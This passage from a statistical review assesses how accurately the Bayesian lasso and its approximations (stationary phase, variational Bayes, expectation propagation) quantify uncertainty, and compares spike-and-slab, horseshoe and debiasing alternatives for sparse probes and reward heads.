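| 1 (threshold) | 0 | 0.0765 | 0.0974 | 0.34 | 0.93 |
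| 2 | 1 | 1.000 | 1.010 | 0.10 | 1.07 |

Well below the threshold, the saddle is far from the pole compared with the width of the Gaussian around it, so the Gaussian fits well. Above the threshold, the error in the mean is almost exactly the distance from the saddle to the pole. This distance shrinks like 1/τ, while the posterior standard deviation shrinks only like 1/√τ, so the error soon becomes negligible. At the threshold, the error and the standard deviation both shrink like 1/√τ. The formula's mean approaches 1/√(2τ) and the exact mean approaches 0.80/√(2τ), so even for large τ the formula is about 25% too high, or a third of a posterior standard deviation. The affected range of w also has a width of order 1/√τ, so more coefficients fall in it when labels are scarce.

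Michoel derives the formula for Z as the leading term when τ is large, but in this example its ratio to the exact value (last column) tends to 0.93 at the threshold and 1.08 above it, not to 1. Rescaling a marginal to integrate to one cancels most of this error. If the features are uncorrelated, Z₋ⱼ(b) does not depend on b and the rescaled marginal is exact. If they are correlated, changing b can move other coefficients across their thresholds, and the error then distorts the shape of the marginal. Intervals from the marginals should still be more reliable than the formula for the mean.

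### Tests on real data

Michoel compared the marginals with histograms of 10,000 Gibbs samples on two datasets: the diabetes data that Park and Casella used, and leukaemia data with 72 patients and 3,571 genes. Michoel chose penalties that gave 5 and 10 nonzero lasso coefficients. For each dataset, the paper shows one coefficient that the lasso sets to zero, one at the threshold and one clearly nonzero. All six marginals were visually indistinguishable from the histograms. A version that requires less computation, replacing each integral by the minimum of H, was often very inaccurate for the nonzero coefficients.

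This comparison with the Gibbs sampler is good evidence of numerical accuracy, although it covers only six coefficients and does not quantify the error. It is not evidence of calibration, because the sampler draws from the same posterior with the same fixed μ and τ.

In the largest experiment, Michoel predicted the response of 474 cancer cell lines to each of 17 drugs. Each of ten folds used the 1,000 genes most correlated with the response, with about 427 cell lines for training and the other 47 for testing. Michoel chose among 130 combinations of μ and τ by inner cross-validation. The stationary phase method took about 30 seconds per fold, or 0.023 seconds per fitted model, compared with 44 seconds per fold for a Gibbs sampler that fitted one model and sampled its hyperparameters as it ran. This comparison covers only posterior means, because predicting the response requires one saddle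 point and no marginals. Bayesian methods tended to predict better than the ordinary elastic net and ridge regression, especially for the most predictable drugs. The Bayesian lasso, Bayesian elastic net and horseshoe differed little from one another.

Michoel chose τ to maximize the correlation between predicted and actual responses, and did not measure coverage. Correlation depends only on the predicted means, so this tuning could select a τ that gives good predictions but intervals of the wrong width. For one drug, the best τ was about 3,160, which implies a noise variance of 427/3,160, or 14% of the variance in the response. The procedure does not check that figure against the actual prediction errors.

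### What the method requires

The saddle equations require C to be invertible. With more features than labels, XᵀX/(2n) is not invertible, so Michoel adds a ridge term that increases each diagonal entry of C, by 0.1 in these experiments. The model is then a Bayesian elastic net, whose prior is a double-exponential multiplied by a Gaussian. The ridge term changes the penalty on small coefficients only slightly. With the leukaemia settings, a coefficient of 0.1 has a ridge penalty of 0.001 and a lasso penalty of 0.037.

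The method also takes μ, τ and the ridge term as known. For the diabetes and leukaemia data, Michoel set τ by an approximate maximum a posteriori rule:

τ = (p + n/2) / L,

where L is the smallest achievable value of the penalised loss. Setting all coefficients to zero gives a loss of 1/2 on standardised labels, so L is at most 1/2 and τ is at least 2p + n. The implied noise variance n/τ can therefore never exceed n/(n + 2p). For the leukaemia data this ceiling is 1.0% of the label variance, and the rule chose 0.7%. For a probe with 80 labels and 4,096 activations, the rule would put the noise below 1% even if the labels were coin flips. Intervals based on such a τ would be far too narrow. A probe builder would need to estimate the noise another way, or average over τ as a full sampler does.

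The amount of computation depends on whether the user needs marginals, and how many. For 590 labels and 65,000 autoencoder features, ten passes through the cubics take roughly 400 million operations, or less than a second. A marginal takes much more computation because each grid value needs its own determinant. When features outnumber labels, Michoel reduces this from a p × p to an n × n determinant, but building the smaller matrix still takes about n²p operations, as many as one cycle of the joint Gibbs sampler. A grid of 100 values for one coefficient thus takes as many operations as about 100 cycles, so running 10,000 Gibbs cycles takes less computation once the user wants more than about 100 marginals. At a trillion operations per second, marginals for all 65,000 features would take about 41 hours, compared with four minutes for the sampler.

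Predictive intervals have the same drawback because every new text needs its own grid, whereas stored Gibbs draws give an interval for any text after a series of dot products. The stationary phase method is currently suited to computing posterior means for a whole dictionary, or marginals for a short list of features.

### From squared loss to logistic likelihood

The derivation depends on the Gaussian likelihood having a Gaussian Fourier transform. The logistic likelihood has no such convenient transform. Michoel sketches an extension that replaces C with the curvature of the logistic loss at the saddle, which the algorithm would have to update as it moves. It remained open how often to update the curvature and how much accuracy would be lost. As of December 2026, no published work appears to have carried out the extension.

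Fitting yes-or-no labels with squared loss would avoid the problem, but a linear prediction can fall below 0 or above 1, and the label noise is not constant. For a reward head, all the labels equal 1, so standardising them would divide by zero unless the user first reverses the order of some pairs.

Another option is to replace each label's logistic log likelihood with a quadratic. *Spike and slab variational Bayes for high dimensional logistic regression* (Ray, Szabó and Clara, 2020) uses a standard quadratic lower bound that touches the true curve at a predicted log-odds of ±η. The resulting posterior has the form exp(−τH(β)), so Michoel's method could be applied. But the bound overstates how informative a label is. At η = 2 its curvature is 0.19, compared with 0.105 for the logistic log likelihood, so an interval based on the bound alone would be about 26% too narrow. *Logistic Variational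 Bayes Revisited* (Komodromos, Evangelou and Filippi, 2024) derives a tighter bound that is much faster to compute than Monte Carlo estimates, but it is not quadratic in this simple way.

*Laplace approximation in high-dimensional Bayesian regression* (Barber, Drton and Tan, 2015) bounds the error of a Gaussian approximation at the peak of the likelihood for logistic regression with only a few features. The bound applies to the relative error in the normalising integral and holds simultaneously for all small subsets of features. For q features and n labels, it is a constant times √(q³ log³(n)/n). With 590 labels, the square root is 0.66 for one feature and 7.4 for five, so the guarantee is weak for probes.

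*Discretization approximation* (Xiong, 2025) avoids both the corner and the logistic curve by evaluating the posterior density at many scattered points and treating the values as probabilities. The method needs no derivatives, and Xiong reports good results in high-dimensional examples. But its worst-case error bound grows quickly with dimension. For one standard choice of points, the bound is proportional to (log M)^p/M, which is about 250,000 for a million points and ten coefficients. The error can be much smaller than this bound with smoother densities and better point sets, but a posterior with corners in thousands of dimensions is a hard case.

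### Variational approximations

Variational inference, which Duan and colleagues used for their reward head, usually minimises the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the approximation to the posterior. This divergence heavily penalises placing probability where the posterior has little, so the approximation tends to be too narrow.

For the Bayesian lasso, *A practical tutorial on Variational Bayes* (2021) gives a variational approximation that treats the coefficients, the random prior variances and the noise as independent groups. The coefficients have a joint Gaussian distribution with mean (XᵀX + D)⁻¹Xᵀy, where D now contains the average inverse prior variances. The algorithm alternates between updating this Gaussian and updating the variances until both converge. In the one-coefficient example with σ and λ fixed at 1, the mean and variance both converge to 0.445, which gives a standard deviation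 of 0.67, compared with the exact value of 0.75.

Many faster versions also use a mean-field approximation, which treats the coefficients as independent. If two coefficients have a Gaussian posterior with correlation r, the mean-field interval for each is too narrow by a factor of √(1 − r²). The coefficients of two nearly duplicate activations, with r = −0.95, would get intervals less than a third of the correct width. *A variational Bayes approach to inference for low-dimensional parameters* (2024) reports that such overconfidence is common, including in the marginals of sparse models. However, *Variational approximations of empirical Bayes posteriors in high-dimensional linear models* (2020) proves that, for one data-dependent prior in linear regression, variational intervals for single coefficients reach their stated coverage as the sample grows.

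Ray and colleagues measured coverage in sparse logistic regression. Under their spike-and-slab prior, each coefficient is either exactly zero or drawn from a double-exponential distribution, so the model is related to the Bayesian lasso but not identical to it. They simulated 250 labels and 500 independent features, and repeated each test 200 times.

| Standard deviation of features | Nonzero coefficients | Coverage of nonzero coefficients by 95% intervals | Average length |
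|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, each equal to 2 | 100% | 2.87 |
| 0.25 | 5, each equal to 4 | 82% | 2.56 |
| 2 | 10, each equal to 6 | 94% | 2.27 |
| 0.5 | 15, drawn between −2 and 2 | 38% | 1.33 |

In every test, the intervals for the zero coefficients had almost no width and covered zero at least 99% of the time. Average coverage over all 500 coefficients was therefore about 97% even in the last test, where the intervals missed most of the real effects. Ray and colleagues note that many effects in the last test are too small to detect, and that even an exact posterior cannot cover such effects consistently. They did not compute the exact posterior, so the test doesn't show how much of the error comes from the approximation and how much from miscalibration of the posterior.

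### Expectation propagation

Expectation propagation also produces a Gaussian, but fits it differently. The posterior is a product of factors, one for each label and one for each coefficient's prior. The algorithm gives every factor a Gaussian stand-in, then improves the stand-ins one at a time:

1. Divide the current approximation by the stand-in for one factor.
2. Multiply the result by the exact factor.
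3. Compute the mean and variance of this hybrid distribution.
4. Choose a new stand-in that gives the overall Gaussian the same mean and variance.

The corner is not a problem because the algorithm integrates over it instead of differentiating. For a double-exponential prior factor, the hybrid in step 3 has the same form as the exact one-coefficient posterior, so the formulas of Davoudabadi and colleagues give its moments. Logistic factors usually need a one-dimensional numerical integral. *Inferential applications of the moments of the logit-normal distribution* (2026) shows that this integral reduces to the average of a logistic function over a Gaussian and two derivatives of that average.

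The table compares the two Gaussian approximations with the exact posterior for the one-coefficient example. The last column gives the exact posterior probability inside each interval.

| | Mean | Standard deviation | 95% interval | Exact probability inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact posterior | 0.50 | 0.75 | −0.84 to 2.13 | 95% |
| Variational Gaussian | 0.45 | 0.67 | −0.86 to 1.75 | 92% |
| Expectation propagation | 0.50 | 0.75 | −0.96 to 1.97 | 95% |

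Expectation propagation matches the exact posterior mean and variance here because there is only one non-Gaussian factor. Its interval is still slightly too far to the left because a Gaussian cannot reproduce the posterior's skew.

*Leave Pima Indians alone* (Chopin and Ridgway, 2015) has the best measurements with many factors. It compares fast approximations with very long Gibbs runs, scoring each approximate marginal from 0 to 1 by its overlap with the exact one. On eight datasets with up to 52 coefficients, using a logistic likelihood and a heavy-tailed Cauchy prior, expectation propagation scored about 0.99 throughout. Shifting the mean of a Gaussian marginal by 0.025 standard deviations would give the same score. The Laplace approximation was less accurate and sometimes far off. Expectation propagation took at most seven times as long as Laplace.

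Chopin and Ridgway then tried three larger problems with a Gaussian prior and a probit likelihood, which replaces the logistic function with the normal distribution function. Accuracy stayed high with 61 and 95 coefficients but began to decline with 180. All their datasets had more labels than coefficients, and they did not test a double-exponential prior.

Expectation propagation used to require too much computation for thousands of features. Anceschi, Fasano and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable expectation propagation for generalized linear models*, reduced one pass over the data from about p²n operations to pn × min(p, n) for a Gaussian prior. For 590 labels and 4,096 activations, this is 1.4 billion operations instead of 10 billion. A reward head with 62,000 preference pairs needs about a trillion operations per pass, as much as one cycle of a logistic Gibbs sampler. If 20 passes were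 enough, the fit would take about 20 seconds, compared with about three hours for 10,000 sampling cycles. A double-exponential prior would add a factor for each coefficient, but the Gaussian approximations to these factors form a diagonal matrix, so similar savings should be possible.

Hernández-Lobato and Hernández-Lobato (2011), in *Convergent Expectation Propagation in Linear Models with Spike-and-slab Priors*, found that standard expectation propagation may fail to converge on very small training sets. Their alternative always converges, and was often more accurate when the standard algorithm failed.

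Anceschi and colleagues list lasso-penalised regression among the models for which expectation propagation has worked well. But there seem to be no published measurements of how accurate its marginals are when a sparse probe combines a logistic likelihood, a double-exponential prior, and many more features than labels. With 590 labels and 4,096 activations, 10,000 Gibbs cycles, each solving a system of n equations, take about 14 seconds in total on the workstation assumed earlier. A probe builder could therefore check the approximate marginals against Gibbs samples on a few concepts before relying on them for hundreds.

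## Why the exact posterior misstates uncertainty when few features matter

When only a few of many features have real effects, the Bayesian-lasso posterior, even when computed exactly, is too spread out for the features with no effect and too close to zero for those with real effects. Both errors come from using one λ for every coefficient.

### One λ for noise and for real effects

The clearest proof uses a model with one noisy measurement of each coefficient, yᵢ = βᵢ + εᵢ, where the noise has standard deviation 1. In regression terms, X is the identity matrix and n = p. Rescaling turns any regression with uncorrelated features of equal length into this form. Theorem 7 of *Bayesian linear regression with sparse priors* covers the case where every true coefficient is zero and √n/λ tends to infinity. For some constant δ > 0,

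E₀ Π(‖β‖ ≤ δ√n · min(1/λ, 1) | y) → 0 as n → ∞.

Here ‖β‖ is the Euclidean length of the coefficient vector, Π(· | y) is posterior probability, and E₀ is the average over datasets with no real effects. For λ above 1, the posterior probability within a distance δ√n/λ of the truth therefore goes to zero.

A standard choice for the lasso penalty is λ = √(2 log n), which is larger than every noise value in most datasets. With s real effects, the lasso estimate then has a squared error of order s log n, close to the best that any method can guarantee. But draws from the posterior have a squared error of at least order n/log n, which is far larger when s is small.

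When a coefficient's true value is zero, its likelihood has a width of about 1 and its prior has a width of about 1/λ. If λ is large, the likelihood is nearly flat where the prior is concentrated, so the posterior is almost the same as the prior, with a mean square of about 2/λ². Over n such coefficients, the mean squares add up to about 2n/λ². Raising λ reduces this sum but also pulls the estimate of every large real effect towards zero by λ.

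The posterior mode, which is the lasso estimate, avoids this conflict because it sets a coefficient to exactly zero whenever |yᵢ| ≤ λ. Null coefficients therefore add almost nothing to its error, however many there are.

Bhattacharya, Pati and colleagues (2012), in *Bayesian shrinkage*, trace such failures to the low prior probability near sparse vectors. A double-exponential prior makes any one coefficient likely to be small, but makes it extremely unlikely that nearly all of them are close to zero together. They use a general result that the posterior probability within distance t of the truth tends to zero if the prior probability within t, divided by the prior probability within some larger distance r, shrinks faster than e^(−r²). The data then cannot make up for the low prior probability near the truth.

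### An example with 4,096 coefficients

Suppose we train a probe on 4,096 labelled texts using 4,096 uncorrelated features, each coded as +1 or −1, and the label noise has standard deviation 1. Multiplying every coefficient by √4096 = 64 gives the simple model above. Ten coefficients have a true value of 8 on this scale, and the other 4,086 are zero. The standard λ is √(2 log 4096) = 4.08.

The data barely change the mean square of a null coefficient, which is 0.120 under the prior and averages 0.117 across datasets under the posterior. The table shows the root-mean-square distance from the truth for the lasso estimate and for a random draw from the posterior.

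| Coefficients | Lasso estimate | Posterior draw |
|---|---|---|
| 4,086 null | 0.13 | 21.9 |
| 10 real | 13.3 | 13.7 |
| All 4,096 | 13.3 | 25.8 |

The optimal error is on the scale of √(s log n) = √(10 × 8.32), or about 9, ignoring constant factors. The lasso estimate has an error of the same order, and it sets every null coefficient to exactly zero in about five datasets out of six. The posterior puts practically no probability within 9 of the truth. Across posterior draws, the sum of the squared null coefficients averages 478 with a standard deviation of only about 17, so even an unusual draw is much farther than 9 from the truth.

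A different λ would not help much. The null coefficients contribute roughly 2n/λ² to the squared distance, and the real ones contribute roughly s(λ² + 2). The sum is smallest at λ = 5.35, where the distance is still about 24. In general, the smallest squared distance grows like √(ns), which is much larger than s log n when few features matter.

### Two errors in the intervals

A null coefficient measured at exactly zero gets a 95% credible interval of ±0.65. The interval excludes zero only if the measurement is more than 5.2 from zero, so coverage of null coefficients is practically 100%. Each interval is also shorter than the ±1.96 that least squares would give, so the intervals seem harmless when considered individually.

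A real coefficient of 8 has a posterior close to a Gaussian with mean y − 4.08 and standard deviation 1. Its interval contains 8 only if the noise exceeds 2.12, so its coverage is 1.7%. For a true value of 2, coverage is about 4%. Averaged over all 4,096 coefficients, coverage is still 99.8%.

The excess spread of the null coefficients matters when a prediction adds them up. For a new text, the posterior standard deviation of the null features' total contribution is 0.32 in units of label noise. The actual error in that contribution, using posterior means, has a standard deviation of only 0.11, so the stated uncertainty is about three times too large. This overstatement would mislead a developer who uses the posterior uncertainty to choose which texts to label, but it hardly changes a forecast of the next noisy label.

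Shrinkage of the real effects can instead make the posterior overconfident. If the ten real features have mixed signs in a text, the errors from shrinkage mostly cancel, and the interval is wide enough to cover the rest. If all ten have the same sign, the true score is 1.25, but the posterior predicts about 0.61, with a 95% interval of ±0.64. That interval misses the true score about half the time. Over random texts, the 95% intervals contain the true score about 99.5% of the time, because texts where all ten features have the same sign are rare. An overall coverage test would therefore make the probe look cautious, even though its intervals are unreliable for the texts with the most extreme scores.

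### Predictive distributions

Ročková (2024), in *Adaptive Bayesian Predictive Inference for Sparse High-dimensional Regression*, studied whether the same conflict harms predictive distributions. The task is to predict a new measurement of every coefficient, with noise variance r, from old measurements with noise variance 1. The Kullback-Leibler risk measures the quality of the prediction as the average logarithm of the ratio of the new measurements' true density to their predictive density, so a perfect prediction has risk zero.

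With at most s real effects among n coefficients, the best worst-case risk is about s log(n/s)/(1 + r) when s is a small fraction of n. Write ρ(β) for the risk from one coefficient with true value β. Because these risks add up, a prior reaches the optimal rate only if, up to constants,

- ρ(0) is at most s log(n/s) / ((n − s)(1 + r)), and
- ρ(β) is at most log(n/s)/(1 + r) for every nonzero β.

Ročková's Theorem 1 gives upper bounds on both for the double-exponential prior. With v = r/(1 + r),

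ρ(0) ≤ log(1 + √2/(λ√(πv))) + 4/(λ²v),

ρ(β) ≤ log√(32πλ²/v) + λ²/2 + λ√(2/π) + 4/λ² for every β ≠ 0.

The bound for null coefficients falls as λ grows, while the bound for real ones eventually grows like λ²/2. Theorem 2 then gives a lower bound on the total risk for any vector with at most s real effects. As λ tends to infinity, for a suitable constant a > 0, the total risk exceeds

(n − s) [ (1/√v − 1) · a(1 − Φ(a)) / (2(λ + a)) − (4 + 3/v + 2/(λ√v)) / λ² ].

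The leading term is of order n/λ. When λ is of order √log(n/s), the usual choice for estimation, this term is far above the optimal risk. Ročková concludes that the double-exponential prior cannot give rate-optimal predictive distributions for sparse vectors.

The conclusion is right, but the lower bound is not. For r = 1, the bracket is negative until λ exceeds about 285, so the bound gives no information about any realistic probe. For still larger λ, it contradicts the paper's exact formula for the risk of one coefficient. Applying Jensen's inequality to that formula gives ρ(0) ≤ 1/(vλ²), which eventually falls below a bound of order 1/λ. Expanding the formula for large λ gives

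ρ(0) ≈ (1 + 2r)/(r²λ⁴).

With this corrected rate, the null coefficients require λ⁴ to be at least of order n/(s log(n/s)). The real effects require λ² to be at most of order log(n/s), because the risk for a large effect is ½[log(1 + 1/r) + λ²/(1 + r)]. As s/n tends to zero, n/s grows faster than any power of log(n/s), so no λ meets both requirements.

In the example with 4,096 coefficients and r = 1, the null coefficients each add 0.0074 to the risk, for a total of 30. The ten real effects add another 45, which brings the risk to 75, about two and a half times the optimal rate of 30. Null coefficients do less damage here than in a probe's score because each new measurement has its own noise, which hides a small spread, whereas a probe's score adds thousands of those spreads together.

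### Coverage when features outnumber labels

Most probes have more features than labels, so their features cannot all be uncorrelated. Song and Liang (2017), in *Nearly Optimal Bayesian Shrinkage for High Dimensional Regression*, simulated this case and measured coverage separately for real and null coefficients. Three coefficients had true values of 1, 1.5 and 2, the rest were zero, and the noise had standard deviation 1. Song and Liang fixed λ at √(n log p) and simulated 112 datasets for each setting. The table includes the de-biased lasso, a non-Bayesian method that corrects the lasso estimate for shrinkage, to show what coverage was achievable on the same data. All intervals are nominally 95%.

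| Labels, features | Correlation between features | Bayesian lasso, real | Bayesian lasso, null | De-biased lasso, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80, 201 | 0 | 6.0% | 100% | 96% |
| 80, 201 | 0.5 | 3.3% | 100% | 90% |
| 100, 501 | 0 | 2.1% | 100% | 95% |
| 100, 501 | 0.5 | 0.6% | 100% | 91% |

The Bayesian lasso's intervals for real coefficients missed the true values because the posterior means were far off, not because the intervals were too narrow. In the first setting, the intervals were 0.85 long on average, about twice as long as needed if the three real features were known in advance, but the posterior means were off by 0.70 on average.

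With uncorrelated features of equal length, this λ would pull a large effect towards zero by only √(log p/n) = 0.26. The error is larger than this, probably because null coefficients act as extra noise when features outnumber labels. Each has a prior variance of 2σ²/λ², so 198 of them add about 0.93σ² to the label variance. This nearly doubles the effective noise variance, which halves the information about each real effect and roughly doubles the pull, to 0.50. An inflated estimate of σ could account for the rest. The two errors therefore reinforce each other, because the posterior shrinks real effects more when it gives null features more spread.

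For a probe with 80 labels and 4,096 activations, the same calculation implies that the null coefficients would contribute about twelve times as much variance as the label noise if λ = √(n log p) and the activations were uncorrelated with unit variance. A larger λ would reduce that contribution but also penalise real effects more.

Song and Liang also give a general condition under which a continuous prior recovers sparse coefficients at a nearly optimal rate. The prior needs a very narrow peak at zero and enough probability around the real effects. A double-exponential prior meets both requirements only if the real effects are at most of order √(s log p/n)/p. With n = 590 labels, p = 4,096 activations and s = 10 real effects, this is about 0.00009 noise standard deviations. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so failing it does not prove that the posterior is bad. However, they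 report a proof that, under regularity conditions, the Bayesian lasso posterior does not converge to the true coefficients when distance is measured by the sum of absolute errors.

The posterior can still help find features. In the first setting, a selection rule based on it picked 2.3 of the three real features on average and no false ones. The ordinary lasso, tuned by cross-validation, found all three but added 14 false ones. An interpretability researcher could therefore use the Bayesian lasso to shortlist features, but not to report how large their effects are.

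### Learned penalties, denser effects and fewer features

These simulations fixed λ, while Park and Casella estimate it from the data. In the example with 4,096 coefficients, maximum likelihood would choose a λ of about 2.9. The weaker pull towards zero would raise coverage of the real effects from 1.7% to about 17%, but it would also increase the distance between the posterior for the null coefficients and the truth from 22 to 30.

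Theorem 3.7 of Bhattacharya and colleagues shows that this is a general problem. It covers priors whose overall scale has its own distribution, such as a half-Cauchy or an exponential, so that the data can determine how strongly to shrink. Even when the truth has a single nonzero effect, whose square grows faster than log n, the posterior probability within √log n of the truth tends to zero. The theorem does not cover Park and Casella's gamma prior on λ², but that prior gives even less probability to very small scales, so it is unlikely to do better. Theorem 3.8 covers a scale set in advance that shrinks with log n at the rate suited to the lasso estimate. The posterior then fails for every true vector with s(log n)² much smaller than n, whatever the sizes of its effects.

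That condition also shows when the argument weakens. With λ = √(2 log n), the distance due to null coefficients is no larger than the optimal scale once s reaches about n/(log n)². For 4,096 coefficients, that is only about 59 real effects, or 1.4% of the features. If a concept depends on hundreds of activations, excess spread from null coefficients is no longer the main problem. But λ still shrinks large effects, so their coverage remains poor unless λ is smaller.

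Bhattacharya and colleagues simulated both sparse and denser cases. They compared the squared error of the lasso estimate with that of the posterior median under two priors: the double-exponential and the heavier-tailed horseshoe. With 200 coefficients and real effects of 7, the results were:

| Share of real effects | Bayesian lasso | Ordinary lasso | Horseshoe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 64.8 | 41.8 | 15.8 |
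| 20% | 133.2 | 137.2 | 72.2 |

When a fifth of the effects were real, the Bayesian lasso no longer did worse than the ordinary lasso, but the horseshoe was still much better. The Bayesian lasso had slightly lower error than the horseshoe when many of the effects were weak. In a test with 1,000 coefficients, ten effects equalled 10 and another 90 shared a smaller value. When that value was 2, the Bayesian lasso had an error of 299 and the horseshoe 307. When it was 7, the errors were 493 and 169. These figures measure point estimates, so they do not show that the Bayesian lasso's intervals were calibrated in the cases where it did well.

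With few features, λ can be small enough for both errors to be minor. Park and Casella estimated λ = 0.24 for ten diabetes variables. If the variables were uncorrelated and had unit length, this λ would pull the estimate of each large effect towards zero by about a quarter of its standard error, and 95% intervals would still cover the true effect about 94% of the time.

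## Sparse methods with better-founded intervals

A single λ cannot keep thousands of null coefficients close to zero without also shrinking the ten nonzero ones. Spike-and-slab and horseshoe priors avoid this by letting shrinkage differ between coefficients. Debiasing keeps the lasso but undoes its shrinkage one coefficient at a time. A recent alternative leaves the shrinkage in place and aims only for intervals with correct coverage on average.

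### Spike-and-slab priors

A spike-and-slab prior draws each coefficient from a double-exponential with probability r and sets it to zero otherwise. Because r controls how many coefficients are nonzero, λ only has to describe their sizes and can be small.

In the earlier example with 4,096 coefficients, ten had a true value of 8 and the noise had standard deviation 1. The table shows the root-mean-square distance of a posterior draw from the truth, with r = 10/4,096 and λ = 0.25.

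| Coefficients | Bayesian lasso | Spike-and-slab |
|---|---|---|
| 4,086 null | 21.9 | 5.3 |
| 10 real | 13.7 | 4.5 |
| All 4,096 | 25.8 | 7.0 |

The 95% credible interval is the single point zero for about 99.6% of the null coefficients. Coverage of the nonzero coefficients rises from 1.7% to 94%. But coverage is only about 16% for a nonzero coefficient of 2, because a measurement near 2 looks like noise. The posterior probability that a coefficient is nonzero is 0.35% after a measurement of exactly 2.

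Theorem 6 of *Bayesian linear regression with sparse priors* describes the posterior when features are correlated. For a set S of k features, let X_S hold their columns and let β̂_S be the least-squares estimate that uses only those features. With noise variance 1, the posterior is approximately a weighted mixture of normal distributions,

Σ_S w_S N(β̂_S, (X_SᵀX_S)⁻¹),

where each component sets the coefficients outside S to zero. The weights are

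w_S ∝ [π(k) / C(p, k)] (λ/2)ᵏ (2π)^(k/2) det(X_SᵀX_S)^(−1/2) exp(½‖X_S β̂_S‖²).

π(k) is the prior probability of k nonzero coefficients, and C(p, k) is the number of sets of that size. The exponential gives more weight to sets that fit the labels well. Every added feature improves the fit, so π(k) has to fall by a factor of at least a fixed power of p with each one. The fixed r in the example penalises added features less than this, but a suitable prior on r is strict enough.

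The theorem also requires λs√(log p)/‖X‖ to tend to zero, where ‖X‖ is the length of the longest column of X. With 590 labels, 4,096 activations of unit variance and ten real effects, this quantity is 1.2λ, so a λ of 0.05 would be reasonable. The remaining condition, compatibility, rules out combinations of other features that closely approximate the real ones, such as an exact duplicate of a real feature.

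Corollary 2 shows that the mixture collapses to one normal distribution if every nonzero coefficient is larger in magnitude than a constant times √(s log p)/‖X‖. Almost all the weight then goes to the true set of features, and the posterior matches the least-squares result for that set, as if it had been known in advance. The coverage of 95% intervals for each nonzero coefficient tends to 95%, and the intervals for null coefficients shrink to the point zero.

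For the probe with 590 labels, √(s log p) is 9.1, so each real effect must be at least about nine standard errors, times an unspecified constant. The same paper lowers this threshold to about √(log p), or 2.9 standard errors, if no two features have a correlation above roughly 1/(8s), which is 0.0125 for ten real effects. With 590 labels, the largest sample correlation between any two features would be about 0.23 even if all 4,096 features were independent and random. Meeting the limit would take more than 200,000 labels. The constants in these proofs are conservative, so the method may work well even when these conditions aren't met, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this for a typical probe.

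The other difficulty is computation. There are about 3.6 × 10²⁹ ways to choose ten features from 4,096, so a sampler has to search for the sets with most of the posterior probability. The paper's 2015 survey of algorithms included some that were feasible for hundreds or thousands of features. A simple sampler updates one coefficient at a time, choosing between zero and a draw from the Lasso distribution of Davoudabadi and colleagues. One pass takes about np operations, as it does for the Bayesian lasso. But the sampler can get stuck when two features are near-duplicates, because swapping them requires passing through a set that fits badly.

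### The horseshoe prior

The horseshoe avoids the search over sets by giving each coefficient its own scale:

βⱼ ~ N(0, ω²uⱼ²), with uⱼ drawn from a half-Cauchy distribution.

The shared scale ω is small when few features matter. The half-Cauchy distribution has a heavy tail, so uⱼ can still be very large for a feature that does matter, and that feature's coefficient is then shrunk only a little. A Gibbs sampler for this prior can use the same joint Gaussian draw as Park and Casella's.

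Van der Pas, Szabó and van der Vaart (2017), in *Uncertainty Quantification for the Horseshoe*, worked out which coefficients the intervals cover when there is one noisy measurement per coefficient. The answer depends on the true value. If ω tends to zero at the rate suited to the sparsity, the intervals cover:

- nearly all coefficients no larger than a multiple of ω;
- nearly all coefficients clearly above √(2 log(1/ω));
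- almost none of those in between, even after widening every interval by a fixed factor.

In the example with 4,096 coefficients, the suggested ω is (s/n)√log(n/s) = 0.006, which puts the upper boundary at 3.2. If ω has to be estimated from the data, the guarantee for large effects starts at √(2 log n) = 4.1. The guarantee covers an effect of 8 in both cases, but an effect of 2 falls in the gap below the upper boundary because the posterior shrinks its measurement like noise and concentrates near zero.

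The positive results also require widening the intervals. For 95% intervals and a 5% miss rate, the formulas multiply the width by about 1.5 for large coefficients and about 140 for tiny ones. The factor of 140 is probably an artefact of the proof. In simulations by van der Pas and colleagues, unwidened intervals almost always covered the zero coefficients, and covered larger nonzero coefficients more often than smaller ones. One simulated dataset had 200 coefficients, with five equal to 7, five equal to 1.5 and the rest zero. The intervals covered all the zeros, all five large coefficients and two of the five intermediate ones.

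No other method can close this gap without a tradeoff. A confidence region that is valid for every possible coefficient vector must have a squared diameter of at least order √n, while a region that takes full advantage of sparsity has one of order s log(n/s). For n = 65,000 coefficients with s = 10 real effects, these are about 255 and 88, ignoring constants. A method with the smaller region must therefore miss some true vectors, and the horseshoe misses those with many effects just below the detection threshold.

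Zhai and Ročková (2026), in *Horseshoe Predictive Inference*, studied forecasts of new measurements, the task on which the double-exponential prior cannot reach the optimal rate. They proved that if s is known and ω is set accordingly, the horseshoe's worst-case Kullback-Leibler risk approaches the best possible value. Convergence is slow. In the example with 4,096 coefficients, when the new measurements are as noisy as the old ones, the best possible value is 30, the leading term of their upper bound for the horseshoe is 44, and the Bayesian lasso's risk is 75.

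When s is unknown, their result holds only if every real effect exceeds a minimum size. In their simulations, the posterior for ω follows the number of strong effects rather than the number of nonzero ones, so weak effects are shrunk as if they were noise, which may explain this requirement. Their theorem concerns the quality of whole predictive distributions, not the coverage of intervals. Like the coverage results, it assumes that features are uncorrelated and have equal length, which is not true of activations.

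### Debiasing one coefficient

Someone who wants an interval for one feature, chosen in advance, can keep the lasso estimate β̃ and correct a single coordinate:

β̂₁ = β̃₁ + X₁ᵀ(y − Xβ̃) / ‖X₁‖².

The correction regresses the lasso's residuals on feature 1 and adds back whatever signal the penalty removed. Yang (2019), in *Posterior asymptotic normality for an individual coordinate in high-dimensional linear regression*, uses this simplified form of a method by Zhang and Zhang. Its error has two parts:

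β̂₁ − β₁ = X₁ᵀε/‖X₁‖² + Σⱼ≥₂ γⱼ(βⱼ − β̃ⱼ), with γⱼ = X₁ᵀXⱼ/‖X₁‖².

The first part is exactly normal with standard deviation σ/‖X₁‖. If the second part is negligible, β̂₁ ± 1.96σ/‖X₁‖ is a 95% interval whatever the size of β₁. The second part is the sum of the lasso's errors in the other coefficients, weighted by those features' correlations with feature 1. It is at most the largest |γⱼ| times the sum of the absolute errors. When the correlations are no larger than chance would produce, this bound is of order s log p/n, which is small compared with 1/√n only if s log p is much smaller than √n.

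With ten real effects and 4,096 activations, the ratio of s log p to √n is 9.3 for a probe with 80 labels, 3.4 for one with 590, and 0.33 for a reward head with 62,000 preference pairs. The theory therefore fits reward heads much better than probes, at least if the labels are graded.

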